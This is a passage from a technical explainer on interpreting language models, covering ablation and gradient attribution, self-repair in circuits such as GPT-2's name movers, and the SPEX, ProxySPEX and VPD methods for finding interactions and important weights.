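passes for each batch of examples, or 145 for GPT-2 small. Huang's whole experiment took less than four minutes without a graphics processor. In larger models, a single evaluation may mean generating full answers to a hundred mathematics problems. Bair and colleagues needed 1,024 evaluations to test every head in Llama-3.1-8B once, and 5,120 to choose five heads one after another, testing all the heads again each time. They reduced this to as few as 100 by ablating random groups of heads together. But the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in their MLP blocks, far too many to ablate one by one.

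Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can calculate in one backward pass how steeply an output changes with every value inside the network. If f is a single number, such as the log-probability of the right answer, the effect of replacing a head's output z with a is approximately

$$f_a(x) - f(x) \approx (a - z) \cdot \nabla_z f(x)$$

where ∇_z f(x) is the slope of f with respect to z. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head and neuron at once. If the replacement values come from another input, we need a second forward pass to get them.

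The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from z to a. In the earlier example, where the later layers square the head's output, the slope is 6 when the head outputs 3. The estimated effect of replacing the 3 with 0 is −18, but the true effect is −9. A flat stretch is worse because it can hide an effect completely. Suppose the later layers return the head's output up to a limit of 1. At 3 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0, but setting the head's output to 0 lowers the later layers' output from 1 to 0. Attention has a similar flat stretch when a head gives nearly all its weight to one word, because small changes in the head's inputs then hardly alter the weights. Li and Janson object more generally that gradients describe a model only locally and can misjudge a component's importance when the model is highly nonlinear.

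We can reduce the error as Integrated Gradients does, by averaging the slope at m points between the replacement and the original value:

$$(a - z) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f\!\left(a + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - a)\right)$$

With five points, the estimate becomes −10.8 for the squaring example, where the true effect is −9, and −0.6 for the example with a limit, where the true effect is −1. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) applies this method to the components of language models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG, typically with five to eight points, to find attention heads that emerge when a model learns to reason.

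More points don't remove every error. As Park and colleagues describe it, EAP-IG moves the whole input gradually from one text to another, so the outputs of all the heads change together. Suppose two heads both output 1 and the model multiplies their outputs. Setting either output to zero lowers the product by 1. If both outputs move from 0 to 1 together, the average slope for each head is 1/2, so the method gives each head an effect of 1/2. The Shapley value would divide the interaction the same way, but an ablation measures the leave-one-out effect, which is 1 for each head.

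Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP (relevance patching), which replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same as it passes back through the layers. Both methods are meant to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output, but their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so they can't both be close to the true effects. Of all the components that either method selected for a given task, 23% were selected by both. When EAP-IG was used on two different tasks, 56% of the components selected for either task were selected for both. Changing the method therefore changed the selected components more than changing the task did.

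A gradient is safer for choosing which heads to ablate. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores would take 51 evaluations instead of 1,025 and would show which of those scores were too high. It wouldn't identify heads left out of the 50 because their scores were too low, as can happen where the gradient is close to zero. Ablating a random sample of the other 974 heads would give a rough estimate of how many the gradient had missed.

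## Name-completion heads and their backups: when the rest of the network compensates

Ablating a head can have little effect even when the model was relying on it, because later parts of the model may compensate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while studying how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

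The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and a difference that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

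The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform a task. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to three name mover heads, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. After that drop, the right name would still be about 29 times as probable as the wrong one.

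After the ablation, heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers. Four work much like the original name movers, while others copy both names or favour the wrong one. The model also has two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit in the intact model. Without the name movers, they lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it, which also helped the model recover.

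### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

To measure compensation, we need to separate what a head contributes from what the model loses without it. Every head and MLP block in a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. If we hold the last scaling step fixed, a word's logit is the sum of these components' contributions.

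Suppose we replace a head's output z with a. Let m(z) be the outputs of the later components when the head outputs z, and f the logit of the right word. The direct effect is the change in f when the later components keep their original outputs, and the total effect is the change when they respond:

$$\text{DE} = f(a,\, m(z)) - f(z,\, m(z)), \qquad \text{TE} = f(a,\, m(a)) - f(z,\, m(z))$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

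$$\text{self-repair} = \text{TE} - \text{DE}$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. Suppose a head contributes 3 units to the logit, and later heads add 2 when we remove it. The direct effect is −3, but the ablation shows only the total effect of −1. Self-repair is the difference, −1 − (−3) = 2.

The same three numbers can come from a network with no backup at all:

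| Contribution to the logit | Backup: intact | Backup: head ablated | Erasure: intact | Erasure: head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A later component | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

In the erasure network, the later component normally cancels 2 of the head's 3 units. When the head is removed, there is nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 1. This drop equals the head's net contribution to the output, so the ablation doesn't understate the head's importance. In the backup network, the ablation does understate it, because the output depended on all 3 units before the head was removed.

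We can tell the two networks apart by ablating the later component as well. The head's Shapley value is 2 in both networks, but the later component's is 1 if it is a backup and −1 if it is an eraser. The backup's value is positive even though it contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

The direct effect is also an incomplete measure of importance. A duplicate token head works by passing information to other heads, so it can matter a great deal without directly adding anything to the correct name's logit.

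### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) measured compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer or MLP block at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

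For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total loss was smaller than the direct loss, even though later layers may also work worse without the input they normally receive. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a direct loss of 3 units would become a total loss of about 0.9.

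The 70% includes both backup and reduced erasure. Some MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. Early in the network, most of the compensation came from attention layers, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from reduced erasure.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backups in GPT-2 came from dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that can work without them. But DeepMind trained its model without dropout, and the model still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the suggestion, but it shows only that self-repair can arise without dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component,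 which would also favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### Single heads and ordinary text

The Hydra experiments removed whole layers, a drastic change, and used only one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens (words or parts of words) where the head's direct effect was largest.

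Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the results of individual ablations.

Rushing and Nanda found that part of the compensation comes from the scaling step that we held fixed above. Before computing its logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If the size is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no later head or MLP block responds, then

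$$\text{TE} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

For example, if the logit is 20, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the total effect is 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11. A 2% change in the scale therefore cancels almost four-fifths of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. In a small Pythia model, they also tested a head with no later heads or MLP blocks that could respond to its removal. Replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the right word's logit purely because of the rescaling, even though the head had been helping.

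Erasure can also be traced to individual neurons. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different prompts involved different neurons. In a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined. We therefore can't find the repair neurons once and disable them before every ablation.

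Backup heads need a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess at the next word. On this view, a later head that can copy names does so only if an earlier head hasn't already. They found that GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and that they start copying names when given the input that the name movers normally read. The backups may therefore be ordinary name movers that come later in the network. As evidence against the general idea, Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, didn't seem to be repaired, though they call this observation anecdotal.

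More recent work suggests that erasure is part of how many models normally operate. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). In the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, the pattern was absent at first and grew stronger as training went on.

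To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output could switch to pointing in the same direction as the removed contribution, restoring some of it. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this restoration may have a separate cause. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

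### Why heads that can each go can't all go together

Even without self-repair, a single ablation can miss an important component. If we remove one sensor from the alarm that sounds when either of its two sensors fires, the other can still set it off without changing how it works.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found many attention heads that looked dispensable in this way. One of their models, which translates English into French, has 96 heads that relate the words of the English sentence to each other. Removing these heads one at a time significantly changed translation quality for only eight of them, and in four of those cases the translations improved. In most layers, the researchers could remove all but one head with little loss of quality.

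The effects of separate ablations don't simply add up, so heads that seem harmless to remove one at a time may not be safe to remove together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, they could take out only about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in BERT, before performance dropped sharply. Their single ablations had shown only that the model could do without one head while it still had all the others. Ranking the heads for removal by a gradient-based score was faster than ranking them by single-ablation results, and it preserved performance better.

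On the name-completion task, GPT-2 still did well when Wang and colleagues ablated any one of its MLP blocks except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first. In their study of lesioned language models, Roll and colleagues likewise found that disabling parts of a single layer caused no detectable language problems in a model with 7 billion parameters, but damaging several layers at once did.

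Researchers can look for redundancy by ablating components in groups, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. But components outside a group can still compensate for its loss, and there are too many possible groups to test them all.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of components is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with everything else ablated. It is specific to the task if ablating it harms that task much more than others. When either sensor can set off the alarm, each is sufficient but not necessary. When both must fire, each is necessary but not sufficient.

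Ablating the three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, so they were not necessary. To test sufficiency, Wang and colleagues kept the full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups and the negative name movers, and ablated all the other heads while leaving the MLP blocks in place. The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came even closer to the full model, but it omits the heads that explain what happens when the name movers are missing.

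Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit still omits something the model can use.

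None of these tests measures specificity, since a component that every task requires will be necessary for each of them. Li and Subramani compared six tasks and measured specificity and what they call consistency, which is whether a model uses the same components for different examples of one task. They scored every component on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consists of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

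In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
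| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks barely vary between examples, and they don't vary much between tasks either. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. By contrast, ablating a task's recurring neurons harms that task much more than it harms others, but those neurons are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

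Addition and name completion were exceptions. The components in addition's circuit but not in another task's were fairly specific to addition, and removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For name completion, ablating the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the task depends mainly on attention heads, as it does in GPT-2 small, or because other neurons compensated.

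Low specificity matters most to someone who wants to remove one ability and leave the others alone. A circuit with low specificity can still play a part in the task. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse general operations, such as retrieving information from earlier in a text, for many purposes.

### Does a specific deficit reveal a function?

Removing a component may disrupt only one task even if the component does not exist to perform that task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether such disruptions reveal a component's purpose, using a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled its transistors one at a time.

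Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the three games. No transistor in the processor is specific to Donkey Kong, though the usual logic of lesion studies would label a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and only one game fails if it relies on that operation in a way the other two don't. Testing more games might show that the transistor wasn't specific to one game, but it wouldn't show that the transistor helps to add numbers.

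Neuropsychologists have a stronger test, the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and damage to another region impairs a different one. This rules out the explanation that one ability is just easier to disrupt. Roll and colleagues found a milder contrast in language models with about a billion parameters. Damage to attention weights was relatively more likely to disrupt fluency and the forms of words, while damage to MLP weights more often made answers vague or off-topic. The difference remained when they compared cases with similar numbers of problems overall.

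Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has a separate part for each ability. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced one in a network without separate modules. They treat their own results as a stress test of the model, not a description of what each component normally does, because removing part of a model can put it in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

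Lesion evidence is defensible because nobody has to rely on it alone. An ablation can identify which components affect an outcome, and other experiments can then examine what those components do. Wang and colleagues had more than ablation to support calling their three heads name movers. Removing the heads hardly changed the output, but the researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the head's top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

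They tested the S-inhibition heads by changing the information these heads carry rather than removing it. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. If the change had merely damaged the model, we would expect the difference to shrink towards zero, since few kinds of damage would reliably make the model choose the other name.

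Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would handle new sentences. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. A comparable test of the microprocessor would take a transistor thought to help add numbers and predict which sums come out wrong without it, not only which game fails to start.

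## Four words in a prompt: searching for interactions in language models

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) removed the dilemma in *SPEX*. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and you might strain a muscle by pulling the lever because you haven't stretched. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

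To find out which words misled the model, they replaced different sets of words in the 47-word story with a marker for an unknown word. With S as the set of words left in place, they recorded

$$v(S) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

The two instances of "trolley" had the most negative SHAP values. SPEX, a method for finding interactions, instead identified a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both instances of "trolley".

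In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues describe a follow-up test. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

This is good evidence that the four words contribute to the failure, because the researchers found them by masking and then confirmed them with a different kind of change. It is weaker evidence about how the words combine. An interaction that requires all four words should disappear when any one of them is removed, so replacing "trolley" should have been enough. Perhaps "tram" is so close in meaning that the model treats the story the same way, or perhaps "pulling" and "lever" cause the failure without "trolley". Trying all 16 combinations of original and replaced words would help settle this, and replacing four other words would show whether the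 choice of words matters.

The explanation also doesn't carry over to other models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, did almost as badly, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials. But for this model, SPEX found an interaction among the words "you haven't yet" and another between "trolley" and the story's first word, "A". Deleting the sentence about stretching raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

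### A three-word example

A 47-word story contains 178,365 sets of four words, and testing them one by one would take far too long. Kang and colleagues make the search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few words. They write the value function as a sum of Fourier coefficients F(T), one for each set of words T:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

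The sign in front of F(T) flips whenever we remove or restore a word in T. These coefficients differ from the interaction terms m(T) used for the sickness score, which appear only when every word in T is present, but we can convert one into the other:

$$m(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{R \supseteq T} F(R)$$

Kang and colleagues search for F(T) because small random errors in v stay small in the Fourier coefficients, whereas they can grow in m(T).

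Suppose a model scores how positive the review "Funny, never fails" is. "Funny" adds 4 points. "Never" and "fails" each subtract 2, but having both adds another 8, so the full review scores 8. The SHAP values are 4 for "funny" and 2 each for "never" and "fails", which don't show that either of those two words alone would lower the score. Five of the eight Fourier coefficients are nonzero: 2 for the empty set, −2 for "funny", −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and 2 for "never" and "fails" together.

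SPEX looks for the large coefficients without calculating each one separately. We start with four runs in which we always keep or remove "funny" and "never" together, so the runs give us only sums of coefficients. The scores are 0 with no words, 2 with only "funny" and "never", −2 with only "fails" and 8 with all the words. For example, (0 − 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 2 is the coefficient of "funny" and "fails" plus the coefficient of "never" and "fails".

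To separate them, we repeat the four runs with "never" reversed, so that we keep it where we removed it before and remove it where we kept it. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "never":

| Sets whose coefficients are added | First four runs | "Never" reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set; funny + never | 2 | 2 |
| Funny; never | −3 | −1 |
| Fails; all three words | −1 | −1 |
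| Funny + fails; never + fails | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, the sum keeps its size but changes sign. If only one coefficient in that row is large, it must belong to a set that includes "never", so we have found the interaction between "never" and "fails". In the second row, the size changes, so the row contains at least two coefficients.

These runs cover all eight sets of words, so we save no runs on a three-word review. For longer texts, SPEX groups the words at random in three different ways and reverses many different combinations of words. The pattern of sign changes then identifies the words in an interaction. Some signs will be wrong because other coefficients interfere, so Kang and colleagues choose the reversals using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover digital messages from noisy signals. With their settings, the basic decoder is guaranteed to work if the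 number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can recover a three-word interaction even if two signs are wrong.

When SPEX finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. This may leave another sum with only one coefficient, which the decoder can then identify. SPEX repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients.

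### Predicting the output for new masks

The coefficients also give a prediction of v for any set of words. Kang and colleagues tested these predictions on 10,000 random masks per text, using R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here v̂ is the prediction and v̄ is the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

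They used 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require operations such as counting or adding numbers in a passage. They masked whole sentences in HotpotQA and single words in the other two. The table gives average R² for some of the lengths they tested:

| Task | Words or sentences | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
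|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

SHAP scores very poorly on this test, which SHAP values aren't designed for. They divide up the model's output for the complete text, while a random mask removes about half the words. Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison because they weight every subset equally, as the random masks do. SPEX beats them in every row, though by only 0.04 on the longer DROP passages.

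The perfect score for the shortest reviews is also less impressive than it looks, because SPEX used 16,128 runs for texts of 8 to 11 words, and an 11-word text has only 2,048 possible masks. The number of runs grows slowly with length, to 27,648 for texts of 37 to 92 words and 43,008 for those of about 1,000 to 2,000, so SPEX is most useful for long texts. Earlier methods that fit every interaction up to a chosen size can be just as accurate on short texts. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, one of them scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67, but the earlier methods become too slow as the number of sentences grows.

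HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of the labelled sentences than the other interaction methods. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three labelled sentences. This is a useful check because the labels don't depend on masking. R² measures how well we can predict the model's response to texts with half the words missing, and the model may handle normal text differently.

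### Smaller interactions inside larger ones

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it probably do too. In the review, the pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient, and so does each word on its own.

They measured how often this holds on film reviews and captioned images, using the largest coefficients SPEX had found. From each coefficient's set, they dropped one word or image patch at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list, which it was more than 80% of the time. They used only cases in which SPEX had reached an R² above 0.9, so the figure may not apply where SPEX works less well.

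ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the language model on each masked text and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. A tree can learn the interaction by splitting on "never" and then, within each branch, on "fails". A tree's Fourier coefficients are easy to calculate exactly, and about 200 of them were enough to keep most of the accuracy. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX to explain the outputs equally well. But fitting the trees takes time, so the whole process was only about three times faster on a small language model and five times faster on a larger model that matches images with captions.

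A greedy tree can miss an interaction whose parts have no separate effects. Suppose a score is 1 when we keep exactly one of two words and 0 when we keep both or neither. The average score is the same whether or not we keep the first word, so splitting on that word alone doesn't reduce the tree's error. SPEX could still find this interaction because it doesn't need the smaller sets to have effects of their own. The boosted trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues simulated functions with ten separate five-way interactions and no smaller ones inside them.

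SPEX can fail too. It can miss rare triggers, so finding them would need a different search. If a model gives a special answer only when a 20-word passphrase is complete, this is a single interaction in terms of m(T), but it has about a million (2²⁰) Fourier coefficients of equal size, so none stands out. A random mask would also leave the whole passphrase intact only about once in a million runs. The sampled outputs could therefore look as if the passphrase had no effect, and the R² on random masks could be nearly perfect.

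### Attention heads and training images

Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, each with 96 heads. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of its heads and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They set the removed heads' outputs to zero and scaled up the remaining outputs, so that removing half the heads in a layer doubled the outputs of the rest.

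They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak predictors and here included no interactions. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. In their overview, Butler and colleagues write that removing heads this way could improve performance on the task. But with 111 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

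In the early layers, most heads contributed separately. Interactions became more important in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. The scaling could create some of these interactions, because it makes each head's output depend on how many others in its layer remain. But scaling wouldn't easily explain why interactions became more important with depth, since the researchers scaled the early layers in the same way. The pattern also doesn't rule out self-repair, which would appear as an interaction too.

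They also looked for interactions among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Here, S is a set of training images, and v(S) is the score that a classifier trained on S gives a test image's correct label, minus the highest score it gives a wrong label. Each S requires a separate classifier, so they used 300,000 classifiers that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data.

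Some groups of training images, often near-duplicates, were redundant, meaning that their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Other groups had a joint effect larger than that sum, such as a sports car and two trucks that helped the classifier recognise a car. The evidence consists mainly of examples like these, and the rule for finding them isn't perfect. For a picture of a frog, it classed two redundant bird images as complementary. Retraining without both images in a pair, and then without each one separately, would test the claimed interaction directly.

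### Learning which weights matter

SPEX and ProxySPEX need someone to decide in advance what the parts are. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to learn the parts from the model's weights. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces, which we can call weight components:

$$W \approx \sum_c b_c\, a_c^\top$$

Given an input x, component c measures how strongly x matches the pattern aᶜ and adds that amount of the pattern bᶜ to the output. A separate neural network predicts each component's causal importance, g, for every token. An importance of 0 means we should be able to remove the component at that token without changing the model's output, and 1 means we must keep it in full.

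To train and test these predictions, VPD multiplies each component by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A component with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. With g = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and with g = 0.3, anything from 0.3 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of r.

This is a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unimportant components together. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant if they were only ablated together. But removing only the first lowers the logit by 3, so VPD has to keep both.

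The stricter test also rules out a trivial solution. We could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and then, for any given text, call all the other components unimportant. Removing all the others at once would leave the output unchanged, even though the components would reveal nothing about how the model works. But turning some of the others back on would change the output.

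The requirement is similar to the logical guarantee that Létoffé and colleagues use to define relevant features. In the alarm that sounds if either sensor fires, training could give one sensor an importance of 1 and the other 0. An importance of 0 means that the component is unnecessary given the ones we kept, but it is easy to misread as meaning that a backup does nothing.

### The training objective

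Nobody can try every combination of masks, so VPD uses two samples. One draws r at random. The other uses gradients to search for values of r that change the output as much as possible. The training loss is

$$L = \beta_1 D_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 G + \beta_4 Q + \beta_5 R$$

The two D terms measure how much the masks change the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. They penalise marking a component unimportant when the model's output depends on it. G grows with the importance values, so minimising it pushes as many of them as possible towards 0. Q also penalises components that are important on many tokens, which discourages packing unrelated functions into one component. R measures the part of the original weights that the components leave out. The β's set the balance between the terms.

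Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, only 205 had an importance above 0 at any one token. The table compares versions of the model by their average loss on new text. The last column shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

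| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on unimportant components | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important 2% of components, the probability of the right next token typically falls by about a fifth. That drop is fairly small for so few components, but the last column shows that it undoes most of the progress made in training.

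The components fail a harder version of the test. When the search for damaging masks took 20 steps, the KL divergence was 0.83. It rose to 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320, which means the model's predictions had changed completely. Some combinations of "unimportant" components are therefore essential to keeping the output intact.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Many unused components may each add a little noise, and a thorough search can find a combination in which that noise adds up and overwhelms the output, even though this would almost never happen otherwise. They suggest asking for robustness to the ablations a researcher might actually perform, but admit they don't know how much robustness is enough. This is a reasonable aim for studying ordinary behaviour, but less useful to someone who needs a guarantee about the worst case.

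Better evidence that VPD isn't simply memorising texts comes from varying the number of available components. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available went from half to four times the original. Transcoders, an alternative method, replace parts of a model with wider layers whose units are mostly inactive. Their number of active units grew roughly in line with the number available.

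The method may need too much compute to use on larger models for now. Judging by its reported dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it explains. Its predictions can also be wrong, though Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better design to make them more accurate.

The VPD results are also a reason to be careful about ablating whole attention heads. The weight components in the model's attention layers were usually spread over several heads. In the second layer, one pair of components directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other components of the same kind had little effect. Ablating a single head would disable only part of this mechanism, along with parts of any others that use the same head.
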